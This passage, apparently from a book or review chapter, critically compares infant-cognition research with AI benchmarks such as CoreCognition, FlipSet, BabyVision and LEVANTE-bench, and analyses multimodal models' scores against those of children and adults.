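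In an experiment by Bruce Hood, Susan Carey and Sandeep Prasada (2000), which Moore and colleagues cite, two-year-olds searching for an object that an obstacle had stopped reached past the obstacle. The infant findings suggest that this search should be easy for them. Clumsiness can't explain the failure, because children of that age can reach well.

One possible explanation is that searching takes more knowledge. The infant sees where the ball is when the screen rises, while the searching child has to work this out in advance. Another is that infants' expectations are strong enough to hold attention but too weak or too limited to guide action. On either explanation, an infant's longer look is evidence of something weaker than what an adult means by "knowing that walls are solid".

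Looking and reaching also gave different results in the helper studies, where the 11-month-olds who preferred helpers showed it by looking. A benchmark should therefore separate the two kinds of task and compare a machine's results on each with those of children who did the same kind of task. A machine that detects impossible films but searches in the wrong place is not performing below the level of a two-year-old, because two-year-olds make the same search error.

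### Innate or learned

Whether infants have an ability is a separate question from whether they were born with it. A five-month-old who expects hidden objects to persist may have learned this from five months of watching things disappear and return.

Spelke claims in her 2024 summary of core knowledge that the systems work from birth. Experiments with infants can't establish this alone, since even the youngest infants in the study by Kunin and colleagues were three months old. Research on animals helps, because experimenters can control everything a newly hatched chick sees. Justin Wood, Ullman, Spelke and others reported in 2024 raising chicks in a virtual world where objects moved to a different place whenever they were out of sight. The chicks still behaved as if hidden objects stay where they are. This is good evidence that a brain can have this expectation without learning it from what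 it sees, although human infants may acquire theirs differently.

Other researchers put more weight on learning. In *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), Jeffrey Elman, Elizabeth Bates and colleagues argued that genes mainly shape the brain's structure and the timing of its development, and rarely specify knowledge directly. Linda Smith and Lauren Slone argued in 2017 that infants' experience is better suited to learning than it might seem, because babies see a few things over and over, from viewpoints that change smoothly. V-JEPA's partial success shows that a network, at least, can learn from video that objects usually persist.

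Kunin and colleagues found smaller reactions in older infants, but this doesn't show that older infants have weaker expectations. They looked for less time at every kind of event, and researchers may give them harder tasks. The age effect is therefore not clear evidence for innateness over learning, which should make expectations stronger.

Benchmark designers can write a test without settling this dispute. DARPA's tests scored built-in and learned knowledge in the same way. The dispute matters more to engineers, who have to decide whether to build the knowledge in or have the system learn it.

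### Which infants psychologists have tested

Common sense is supposed to be nearly universal, but psychologists have studied only a small part of the world's infants. Kunin and colleagues think most of the infants in the papers they collected were probably white and from North America or Western Europe, though many of those papers don't report where families came from or their ethnicity.

Large collaborations have only partly fixed this. The first ManyBabies study tested whether infants prefer infant-directed speech, the high-pitched, sing-song way adults talk to babies. It included 2,329 infants from monolingual homes in 17 countries, but 60 of its 67 laboratories were in Europe and North America, and none were in Africa or South America.

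*Exploring Variation in Infants' Preference for Infant-directed Speech* (Tsui, Carstensen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment at sites in Africa. The 200 infants in the analysis, aged 3 to 15 months, looked on average 6 per cent longer during infant-directed speech than during ordinary adult speech. Their preference did not differ significantly from that of comparable infants in the earlier studies, even though the recordings were of North American mothers speaking English.

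Looking-time methods gave similar results in very different communities, which is encouraging for the methods. These results are only weak evidence about whether the same infants would expect agents to take short routes or walls to stop balls. Those expectations may well be universal, but psychologists have not yet tested them as widely.

### Choosing test items

The safest items about agents are those on goals and efficient action. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis are about agents, and these two expectations are the ones infants showed on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. Testers should measure false belief with tasks that four- and five-year-olds pass. They should leave out the preference for helpers, or score it separately and label it as disputed.

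Test items about objects depend less on infant research than items about social preferences do. A ball can't pass through a wall whatever babies expect, and testers can confirm with adults that a film looks impossible. If the drawbridge result turned out to be an effect of familiarity, a film of a screen swinging through a box would still be a fair test of a machine, though no longer one that five-month-olds had been shown to pass. But no fact about the world makes it an error to like the hinderer, so the only justification for scoring a preference for the helper as correct was the finding that nearly all infants showed it.

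The claim that infants expect solid objects to stop each other is based on a difference between average looking times, often about two seconds. It doesn't mean that each infant would identify the impossible film, and it can't be converted into a percentage of correct answers. A model's score on matched pairs, whether 60 or 90 per cent, therefore doesn't show whether the model does better or worse than infants.

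The fairest comparison is to show children and the machine the same items and compare the pattern of their responses, as the Baby Intuitions Benchmark team did. The infants in that study showed no clear expectation on four tasks, so there is no infant result for a machine to match on those tasks. A network's answers can still be scored against the designers' rules or adults' judgements.

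## CoreCognition: early and late abilities compared in 230 models

Children understand hidden objects years before they understand gears. If a machine's later abilities also depended on its earlier ones, models that do badly on hidden objects should do badly on gears too. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern by giving 230 multimodal models CoreCognition, a set of 1,503 questions about pictures and videos. The models reversed the human order, doing best on abilities that the researchers class as late, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at most of the early abilities. Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack core knowledge and can't acquire it through size alone. But GPT-5 has since come close to the human average on the same test.

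### Twelve abilities in three stages

Li and colleagues assigned twelve abilities to three of Piaget's stages. They left out the preoperational stage because they considered it only a transition. They called the nine abilities in the first two of these three stages low-level and the three in the formal operational stage high-level.

For each ability, the researchers outlined five to ten scenes, many adapted from psychologists' experiments, and twelve annotators turned these into questions. In one scene for permanence, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles the cups, and the model has to identify where the ball is. Twenty online workers then answered the questions, and the researchers rechecked any that the workers consistently got wrong.

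Every question is multiple choice. Some models favour a particular position in the list of answers, so Li and colleagues asked each question once for every option, rotating the options each time. The score is the share of correct answers across all rotations. A model that always picks the first of four options therefore scores 25 per cent.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the original models, GPT-4o and o1. The figures for GPT-5 and for guessing come from *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which later tested newer models on the benchmark.

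| Stage | Ability | Guessing | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Boundary (where one object ends and another begins) | 38.9 | 87.2 | 78.8 | 84.3 | 85.7 |
| Sensorimotor | Continuity (a partly hidden object is still one object) | 26.4 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 69.4 | 78.9 |
| Sensorimotor | Permanence (hidden objects still exist) | 40.0 | 52.9 | 57.0 | 70.0 | 88.1 |
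| Sensorimotor | Spatiality (positions and distances) | 29.4 | 68.0 | 61.2 | 69.9 | 75.6 |
| Sensorimotor | Perceptual constancy (distant things only look smaller) | 49.7 | 81.2 | 87.8 | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| Concrete operational | Physics (how objects fall and interact) | 48.3 | 58.8 | 75.5 | 75.8 | 91.5 |
| Concrete operational | Perspective taking (what someone else sees) | 40.1 | 43.1 | 55.2 | 80.0 | 92.0 |
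| Concrete operational | Conservation (pouring water doesn't change its amount) | 48.4 | 70.0 | 78.4 | 96.3 | 88.9 |
| Concrete operational | Hierarchy (all roses are flowers) | 30.3 | 57.5 | 75.5 | 83.8 | 71.9 |
| Formal operational | Intentions (what someone wants) | 26.7 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 85.2 | 82.0 |
| Formal operational | Mechanical reasoning | 36.5 | 77.5 | 85.1 | 83.4 | 87.7 |
| Formal operational | Tool use | 22.4 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 91.9 |
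| All questions | | | 69.3 | 74.9 | 84.4 | 87.0 |

GPT-4o was close to guessing on perspective taking and not far above it on permanence, but it beat people on intentions and tool use. The best of the original models, o1, finished 12.1 points behind people overall. (The text of the paper gives a gap of 15.9 points, which doesn't match its own table.)

### Correcting for guessing

A raw score of 60 shows more ability on tool use, where guessing scores 22, than on perceptual constancy, where guessing scores 50. Li and colleagues allowed for this by dividing each score by the guessing score. This favours the late abilities, because a perfect score becomes about 4.5 on tool use, a late ability, but only 2.0 on perceptual constancy, an early one. Even people score higher on the late abilities by this measure, averaging 3.2 on the three late ones and 2.2 on the nine early ones.

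Cai and colleagues use a better correction, which measures how far a score has moved from guessing towards perfection:

corrected score = (score − guessing) / (100 − guessing)

GPT-4o's 52.9 on permanence becomes 12.9 / 60, or about 21 per cent. Applying the formula to every row of the table and averaging by stage gives these percentages:

| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | 54 | 65 | 75 |
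| Concrete operational | 27 | 72 | 77 |
| Formal operational | 80 | 84 | 82 |

The main finding holds for GPT-4o, which matched people on the late abilities and did much worse than them on the earlier ones. But it scored lowest on the middle stage, so its scores don't simply rise with the age at which children acquire an ability.

Some of the published scores are probably wrong. Seven of the 30 models listed in the paper have the opposite profile, with fairly high scores on perspective taking and scores near guessing on intentions. One of them, InternVL3-78B, has 73.8 on perspective taking and 34.7 on intentions. When Cai and colleagues ran it again, it scored 31.9 and 82.6, as if someone had swapped the two columns. Six of the seven are reasoning models, which did worse than others on perspective taking according to the paper's text. That also fits a swap. The scores of GPT-4o and o1 don't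 show this problem.

### Bigger models and newer models

Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores on each ability against model size, from 1 billion to 110 billion parameters. On seven of the nine early abilities, all except perceptual constancy and hierarchy, scores improved significantly less with size than they did on the late abilities. On perspective taking, larger models did worse. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models have a stronger egocentric bias, a tendency to report the camera's view instead of the other person's.

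In the GPT-5 family, by contrast, scores rose from the smallest version to the full model. On perspective taking, GPT-5 nano scored 47.3, GPT-5 mini 61.2 and the full model 80.0. On permanence, they scored 42.5, 52.5 and 70.0. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, and they may also differ in training, so these results don't prove that size was responsible. They do undermine Li and colleagues' broader conclusion that current training methods fail to instil these abilities.

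The two studies seem comparable enough for this purpose. Both tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which averaged 68.3 in the first and 69.2 in the second. Its scores on individual abilities differed by up to 11 points, but its perspective-taking scores differed by only half a point. GPT-5's 37-point lead over GPT-4o in perspective taking is therefore very unlikely to come from a difference in testing.

GPT-5 still falls furthest behind people on early abilities, by 18 points on permanence, 16 on physics, 12 on perspective taking and 9 on continuity. The permanence figure is uncertain because the test seems to be small. Nearly all the permanence scores that Cai and colleagues report are multiples of 2.5, which suggests only 40 scored answers, from about 16 questions repeated with the options in a different order. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may have narrowed these gaps further.

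Li and colleagues also tested models trained to reason step by step, which did no better than ordinary versions on ten of the twelve abilities. A prompt that first explained the concept behind the question raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent, the largest gain from any prompt. The researchers take this as a sign that models have some of the knowledge but have trouble retrieving it. However, the explanation may have given answers away. A model that has just read that quantities stay the same when their arrangement changes needs little understanding to answer a question about conservation.

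### Why perspective taking is hard for models

The group had already found this contrast in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024), where models tested on more than 300 items were good at understanding intentions but poor at perspective taking. They offered an explanation based on two ways of understanding other people. One is to apply general rules about behavior, such as that someone reaching for a cup probably wants a drink. The other is to simulate the person's situation, for example by imagining the room from where they sit. Rules may be enough for most questions about intentions, and a model can learn them from text. Working out what a scene looks like from the other side usually takes something more like simulation.

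*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with a simpler test called FlipSet. A typical picture shows a card that reads "81", with a toy monkey on the far side. The model has to choose what the monkey sees, and the answer marked correct is "18", which is "81" turned upside down. On average, 103 models chose correctly 9.0 per cent of the time, while guessing would score 25 per cent. About three-quarters of all their answers gave the camera's view, which in this example is "81".

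The researchers then split the task into parts and tested 24 of the models on the same pictures. The models recognised that the monkey's view differs from the camera's 90.4 per cent of the time. When they had to rotate the characters without considering the monkey's view, they scored 26.1 per cent, about the same as guessing. On the full task they scored 10.3 per cent. Scores on the full task correlated strongly with scores on rotation (0.75) but hardly at all with recognising that the views differ (0.01). Most of these models can apparently recognise that others see things differently but can't work out what they see.

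Combining the two skills seems to be a further problem. Qwen2.5-VL-72B always recognised that the views differ and got 50.5 per cent of the rotations right, so it should have scored about 50 per cent on the full task, but it scored 33.9.

In FlipSet, however, Wang and colleagues describe the card as upright, with the monkey facing its back, so the monkey would see blank paper. The answer "18" is right only if the card lies flat between the monkey and the camera. This confusing scene may have lowered scores on the full task, but it can't explain the poor scores on plain rotation.

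GPT-5 scored 80 per cent on CoreCognition, but it may not have mastered perspective taking either. Cai and colleagues also tested it on MindCube, a set of questions about scenes photographed from several viewpoints. It scored 94.5 per cent when the camera had only turned on the spot, but 38.2 per cent on the largest group of questions, which also involve moving to a new position. Guessing would score 31.8 per cent on that group. On the test as a whole, GPT-5 scored 56.3 per cent and people scored 94.6 per cent.

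### Correlation across models and dependence within one

Li and colleagues also calculated the correlation between models' scores on each pair of abilities. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Some of the late abilities correlated with one another at above 0.65, but permanence, spatiality and continuity correlated only weakly with most abilities from later stages. The researchers conclude that models' late abilities are not built on early ones as they are in humans.

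That conclusion needs evidence about what happens inside a model, because correlations across models don't show whether one ability depends on another. Dancing depends on being able to stand, but the two are almost uncorrelated among healthy adults because everyone can stand. Shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children because both increase with age, but neither depends on the other.

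Poor measurement can also weaken correlations. If most models are close to guessing on an ability, their scores differ largely by chance and tend to correlate weakly with scores on other abilities. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with models that accept only one image at a time, which could attempt fewer than ten of the permanence questions.

Another result in the same paper suggests the opposite. Li and colleagues compared scores on CoreCognition with scores on 26 public benchmarks and on nine higher-level skills from SEED-Bench, a general test of multimodal models. Apart from perspective taking and physics, the abilities in CoreCognition predicted nearly all of these scores well. The researchers present this as support for the view that core knowledge is essential to higher abilities. But the paper reports both weak and strong correlations, and if the weak ones show that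 early abilities don't support later ones, the strong ones should show that they do. A simpler explanation for the strong correlations is that models with better vision do better on almost any test with pictures.

To separate these possibilities, researchers could train one copy of a model on early abilities and another on the same amount of unrelated material, then compare them on late abilities. In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child*, Luo, Li and Deng (2025), three members of the CoreCognition team, suggest a way to provide the early training by generating huge numbers of artificial examples from outline scenes like those behind CoreCognition. They contrast "scaling up", the present method of adding data and parameters, with "growing up", in which complex skills build on simple ones. Their proposal is a version of the route claim, which the experiment would test.

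### Concept hacking

To detect shortcuts, Li and colleagues used a method they call concept hacking. They took 45 questions from CoreCognition and altered each picture to reverse the right answer, which produced 45 matched pairs.

One pair tests perceptual constancy with a picture of a long bridge that runs out to sea. Li and colleagues asked whether the bridge's actual width stays the same from near to far. In the original picture it does, and the bridge only looks narrower in the distance. In the altered picture the bridge itself tapers, so the correct answer is no. GPT-4o said yes to the altered picture too, and explained that the converging lines create an illusion of decreasing width. It had apparently recognised a familiar kind of picture and given the usual answer, much as Claude did with the story about a flower in plain view.

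The table shows how the researchers interpret each combination of answers.

| Original picture | Altered picture | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has the core knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | The model uses a shortcut |
| Wrong | Right | The model lacks the core knowledge and is right by accident |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model lacks the core knowledge |

In the third case, a model might treat bridges as actually getting thinner with distance. It would answer incorrectly about the ordinary bridge, and the same mistake would lead it to the correct answer about the tapering one.

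Most models scored above chance but lower than people on both kinds of picture, and almost none did equally well on both. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered pictures, while others showed the reverse pattern. Both groups included large and small models. *Evaluating Multi-modal Language Models Through Concept Hacking*, a shorter account of the experiment covering 209 models, reports that none came close to human performance.

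These results are good evidence that shortcuts inflated some scores on the original questions, but weaker evidence about any single ability. The 45 pairs cover nine early abilities, or about five pairs each. A model that guesses between two options will get both pictures in a pair right a quarter of the time, so one pair reveals little about a model. The table also doesn't account for bias towards a particular answer. A model that answers yes to every question would be right about the ordinary bridge and wrong about the tapering one, and would look as if it had used a shortcut.

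The biggest omission is that Li and colleagues altered no questions about late abilities. They suspect that models pass those questions by matching patterns, and GPT-4o's 96.9 per cent on tool use may well be partly due to shortcuts. If GPT-4o's late scores are genuine, it acquired late abilities while barely able to take another viewpoint, so early abilities don't always have to come first, contrary to the prerequisite claim. If the scores come from shortcuts, they aren't evidence against that claim and instead support the diagnostic claim.

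### Which abilities come early

The comparison also depends on where the researchers drew the line between early and late, and it is doubtful that two of the three late abilities should count as late. Li and colleagues place the understanding of intentions in the last stage and write that it fully matures at around age 12, but their example is realising that someone who reaches for a cup wants to drink. In Woodward's experiment with the ball and the bear, five-month-olds already seemed to treat a reach as aimed at a particular toy. Li and colleagues themselves cite the study in which ten-month-olds inferred how much an agent valued a goal. Luo and colleagues say that children understand intentions at six or seven and can take another person's perspective at three.

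Tool use has the same problem. The 12-month-olds in Sommerville and Woodward's cloth experiment already understood a simple tool, whereas Piaget's children grasp conservation only at about seven. If intentions and tool use were both moved to the earliest group, GPT-4o's corrected average for that group would rise from 54 to 63 per cent. The only late ability left would be mechanical reasoning, at 65 per cent, so the difference between the earliest and latest abilities would almost disappear. GPT-4o would still be weak on permanence, physics and perspective taking, but these would be particular weaknesses rather than signs of a reversed order of development.

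Luo and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement about ages has led most theorists to give up the idea of distinct stages. They defend a looser claim, that children learn simple abilities first and build complex ones on them. That may be true, but testing it in machines still requires a defensible ranking of abilities from simple to complex.

Li and colleagues deliberately made all of CoreCognition harder than the tasks psychologists give to young children, because many of the models have expert knowledge. Even a question about an early ability can therefore be difficult. Following a ball through a shuffle of cups, for instance, takes attention and memory as well as the knowledge that the ball still exists. This weakens one possible defence of the ranking, which is that the benchmark's questions about intentions are harder than infant experiments. The human scores come from adults, so they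 don't show at what age a child could answer any of these questions.

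## BabyVision and LEVANTE-bench: models scored against children

Unlike CoreCognition, two benchmarks published in 2026 include scores from children. BabyVision gave 80 children a short set of visual puzzles, on which most leading models did worse than three-year-olds. Six months later, models that could write and run code scored close to adults on the full benchmark. LEVANTE-bench uses data from 1,547 children and compares children and models on how many questions they get right, which questions they miss most often, and which wrong answers they choose.

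### Puzzles from children's books

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) present BabyVision, a benchmark of visual puzzles meant to need little language or knowledge. They reviewed textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, and chose 22 types of puzzle in four groups: telling similar shapes apart, following lines, imagining objects in three dimensions and continuing patterns. They chose about 100 example pictures and searched the web for similar ones. They collected roughly 4,000 candidates and kept 388 questions whose answers two experts agreed on. About two-thirds of the questions are not multiple choice, so guessing adds little to a score.

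In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the model has to match each item to its bin. Google's Gemini 3 Pro confused two lines where they crossed, so it swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. In other puzzles, the model has to count the blocks in a stack when some are hidden, or identify which shadow belongs to a figure.

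The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two best models and for 16 adults with university degrees. Each model's score is the average of three attempts at its highest reasoning setting.

| Type of puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the ends of tangled lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Mazes | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Finding the same figure twice | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
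| Counting stacked blocks | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| Views of a solid object | 93.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Logic patterns | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| All 388 questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 14.2 per cent overall. Yet Gemini 3 Pro had scored 92.8 per cent on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures. This contrast supports the diagnostic claim, since few people would expect a system that can answer such questions to lose track of a line it is following.

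Chen and colleagues blame what they call a verbalization bottleneck. They think models turn a picture into something like a description before reasoning about it, and lose whatever is hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an edge. They cite the models' written reasoning, including a missing-piece puzzle in which Gemini described each candidate's "shoulder" or "neck" and missed the exact outline. This is suggestive, but a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it processed the picture.

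If words were the main obstacle, systems that answer by drawing might do better. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions for image generators, which had to mark the answer on the picture, for instance by tracing a path through a maze. The best of three generators averaged 18.3 per cent, and none of them solved a single maze. The generators may simply have weaker vision than the models that answer in words, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but it gives it no support either. (The generator's score is also uncertain. When Chen and colleagues compared their automatic marking with human marking, the same generator got 25.0 per cent on one measure and 26.8 on the other, well above the reported average.)

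### How the children were compared

Chen and colleagues selected 20 of the benchmark's questions and gave them to 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. All the children came from one school population and had a 45-minute class period to finish. On these questions, most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini 3 Pro was consistently above that level, and it was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds.

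On a test of 20 questions, 20 points is four questions. The small number of questions also makes a model's score imprecise. If a model can solve half of all puzzles like these, its score on a random 20 of them will typically be about 11 points above or below 50 per cent. Twenty questions also can't include all 22 types of puzzle. The result is decent evidence that most models were far behind six-year-olds, but it can't establish a model's "visual age".

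Chen and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks "effortlessly". Gemini was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds, so it can't have scored much above 80 per cent, and the three-year-olds scored lower than Gemini. Adults got a fifth of the questions about matching figures wrong, and 22 per cent of those about unfolding a cube. Much of BabyVision is therefore closer to puzzles for older children than to the infant tasks in PIAGET or IntPhys. A model with a low score has a weakness in vision, but it doesn't necessarily lack an ability that babies have.

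The paper doesn't explain how the three-year-olds were given the questions, which they presumably couldn't read. An adult who reads a question aloud may also point at the picture, repeat the instructions or notice that a child has misunderstood. The models got written questions without this help.

### From 49.7 to 90.5 in six months

Developers soon began to report BabyVision scores for their new models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its K3 model in July 2026. The launch page (Kimi, 2026) lists scores for five models that could use Python. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 90.5 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen team reports scores for several models working without code, and for two of them with code as well.

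| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.4 | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6 | not reported |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | not reported |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not reported | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 83.6 |
| Kimi K3 | not reported | 85.7 |
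| GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported | 88.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | not reported | 90.5 |
| Adults | 94.1 | not tested |

The first three scores are from Chen and colleagues' own tests. The others come from developers, who may have used different prompts and settings, so small differences between rows mean little. But the gap between the best model and adults fell from 44 points to less than 4, at least for models that could use code. A similar rise in scores on the text benchmarks took about two years.

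The models also improved without code. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7 per cent, still far below adults, compared with 28.9 for Qwen3.6-27B, a model of the same size. Qwen says the newer model is built on the architecture of Qwen3.5, which is older than both, so better training probably explains most of the gain. Chen and colleagues had suggested that progress might need new designs that keep visual information intact throughout the reasoning, but this gain makes a fixed verbalization bottleneck less likely.

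### Solving a maze with a program

Code can solve some BabyVision puzzles without the kind of perception that they are supposed to test. Consider a maze with black walls on a white background. A model could write a program that does the following:

1. Classify every pixel as wall or passage by its brightness.
2. Mark the pixel at the entrance.
3. Mark every passage pixel that touches a marked one, and repeat until the marks reach the exit.
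4. Trace the marks back to the entrance to get the path.

The model only has to find the entrance and exit of the maze. The program doesn't trace lines visually, and it would work just as well on a maze too large for a person to solve. A similar program could find the odd one out in a grid by cutting the picture into cells and subtracting one from another.

The score with code shows that AI systems can now solve children's mazes, but it doesn't test how well multimodal models follow lines by sight, so they may still do that poorly. This matters for a robot that has to see which cable leads to which socket, because it may not have a clean picture on a white background or time to write a program.

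However, a model that uses code to crop and enlarge part of a picture is doing roughly what a person does by leaning closer. A single score "with Python" combines this use with the maze program, so developers would need to report what the code did.

Scores with code also depend on how well a model programs. Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-27B are one point apart without code but 15 points apart with it, so the newer model apparently makes much better use of the tool. Code also helps on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, where it cut Qwen3.8-27B's mistakes by 46 per cent, compared with 58 per cent on BabyVision.

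Two other rows in Kimi's results suggest that vision is still a weakness. On PerceptionBench, Moonshot's own test of basic visual perception, the five models scored between 47 and 60 per cent. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions, the best models solved 23 per cent without code, even though a question counted as solved if any of five attempts was right. Kimi's page gives no human scores for either test, so the results can't show how far the models are behind people, and the questions may be hard for everyone.

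### What training on similar puzzles changed

A model might also do well because its developer trained it on puzzles of the same kind. To test how much this helps, Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 more puzzles in the same way as the originals, removed duplicates, and trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on them. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a puzzle several times and the software adjusts it to make answers like the correct ones more likely. The model went through the whole set 18 times.

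The model's accuracy rose steadily on the training puzzles and on puzzles held back from the same collection. On BabyVision it rose only from 13.1 to 17.9 per cent, and the gains were uneven.

| Type of puzzle | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a flat pattern | 23.3 | 45.0 |
| Logic patterns | 11.9 | 26.2 |
| Finding the same figure twice | 3.9 | 15.7 |
| Mazes | 20.0 | 15.0 |
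| Connecting the ends of tangled lines | 12.3 | 3.5 |
| All line-following puzzles | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| All 388 questions | 13.1 | 17.9 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on line-following puzzles to the training method, which mainly encourages longer written reasoning. Reasoning in words can help with a pattern that has a rule, but it hardly helps with tracing a line that winds through ten others. These results fit their bottleneck theory, but the evidence is thin because each puzzle type has only a handful of questions, and the drop across all line-following puzzles amounts to about one question out of 83.

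If the model had simply learned the tricks of BabyVision's format, its score should have risen more than five points, so a modest amount of practice is not enough to beat the benchmark. But the model and training set were small, and the training puzzles were easier for the model from the start (34.2 per cent correct). Large developers can do much more training. According to Kimi, Moonshot trained K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, by reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. With training this broad, an outsider can't tell from a score whether a model got better at seeing or had practised on similar puzzles.

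Models may also have been trained on the questions themselves, since BabyVision's pictures came from the web and Chen and colleagues released the benchmark's data. The best check would be to test a model on puzzles made after its release, including some of a type that no benchmark has used. For example, a model that can follow lines should also be able to follow tangled headphone cables in a photograph, but one trained only on puzzles would probably do much worse on the photograph.

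### LEVANTE-bench's children and tasks

LEVANTE-bench draws on the Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE), an international project that gives researchers a shared set of tests for children aged 5 to 12 and collects the results. Tan and colleagues gave six of the project's multiple-choice tests to 22 multimodal models. A total of 1,547 children had already given 309,108 answers. Of these children, 1,020 took the tests at schools in Colombia, 339 at home in Germany and 188 in a laboratory in Canada.

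| Task | What the child or model does | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Picks the picture that matches a word | 4 |
| Sentence understanding | Picks the picture that matches a sentence | 4 |
| Mathematics | Identifies and compares numbers, calculates, and works with fractions | 4 |
| Theory of mind | Answers questions about the beliefs and feelings of people in a story | 2 to 4 |
| Matrix reasoning | Completes a three-by-three grid of pictures | 4 |
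| Mental rotation | Picks the shape that is a turned copy, not a mirror image | 2 |

The models did well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics. In one analysis, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question correctly. Even the best models had trouble with matrix reasoning, and on mental rotation all of them scored about 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing.

Tan and colleagues tried to improve the rotation scores by changing the prompts, adding hints about mirror images and testing three models that other developers had specially trained for spatial reasoning. None of these attempts reliably beat guessing once the team accounted for the models' bias towards one position in the list. One small model reached 62.7 per cent, but guessing with the same bias would do that well about 18 per cent of the time. Models similarly couldn't rotate characters on FlipSet. Specialised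 vision networks can solve mental rotation, so the failure isn't a limit on neural networks in general. The three commercial models in the study, GPT-5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all have successors, and BabyVision's history gives reason to expect that some of these weaknesses have already shrunk.

### Difficulty measured on one scale

A child's percentage of correct answers means little in LEVANTE, because the software chooses harder questions for children who are doing well. A five-year-old who gets 70 per cent of easy sums right and a ten-year-old who gets 70 per cent of fractions right clearly differ in ability. Tan and colleagues therefore use item response theory, a standard method in educational testing. It gives each child an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ, on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

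*P*(right) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

A child whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73 per cent if the child's ability is one unit above the difficulty and falls to 27 per cent if it is one unit below. Tan and colleagues also allow for guessing. With four options, the lowest possible chance is 25 per cent, so a child whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5 per cent chance (a quarter, plus half of the remaining three-quarters).

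The method finds the abilities and question difficulties that best fit all the answers. It can then estimate how a child would have done on questions the child never saw, so all the children and questions can be included in one comparison.

### Comparing tasks and questions

Tan and colleagues first asked whether models and children find the same tasks hard. They correlated each model's accuracy on the six tasks with the children's estimated averages. Larger and more accurate models matched the children better, but even the commercial models matched them less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other. Most of the mismatch came from the models' very high scores on vocabulary and very low scores on mental rotation. With only six tasks, one or two unusual ones can change this correlation a lot.

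LEVANTE-bench also compares which questions within each task were hard for models and for children. If a model solves mathematics problems roughly as children do, it should make most of its mistakes on the problems that children find hardest. The correlations were mostly positive but small, and only slightly higher for larger models. Children found multiplication and fractions hard, while the models had most trouble counting things in a picture. Children also found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones. Models showed the opposite pattern, but their scores were so close to guessing that this result gives little information.

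An overall score hides these differences, as ConceptNet's verbal IQ score did. A model that fails to count seven apples could still match the average eight-year-old's overall mathematics score by doing well on fractions.

### Do small models make young children's mistakes?

The third comparison looks at wrong answers. If many children choose the same wrong picture for a word, they may share a misunderstanding, and a model that learned in a similar way might choose that picture too. Each model answered every question at least ten times, with the options in a different order, so that Tan and colleagues could estimate how often it picks each option. They then measured how far the model's choices are from the children's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

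*D* = sum over the options of *d* × ln(*d* / *m*)

Here *d* is the share of children who choose an option, *m* is the share of the model's answers that choose it, and ln is the natural logarithm. *D* is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they differ more. The table gives an invented question and three invented models.

| Option (invented numbers) | Children | Model A | Model B | Model C |
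|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| First wrong answer | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Second wrong answer | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Third wrong answer | 5% | 5% | 30% | 0% |
| Divergence from the children | | 0 | 0.45 | 10.1 |

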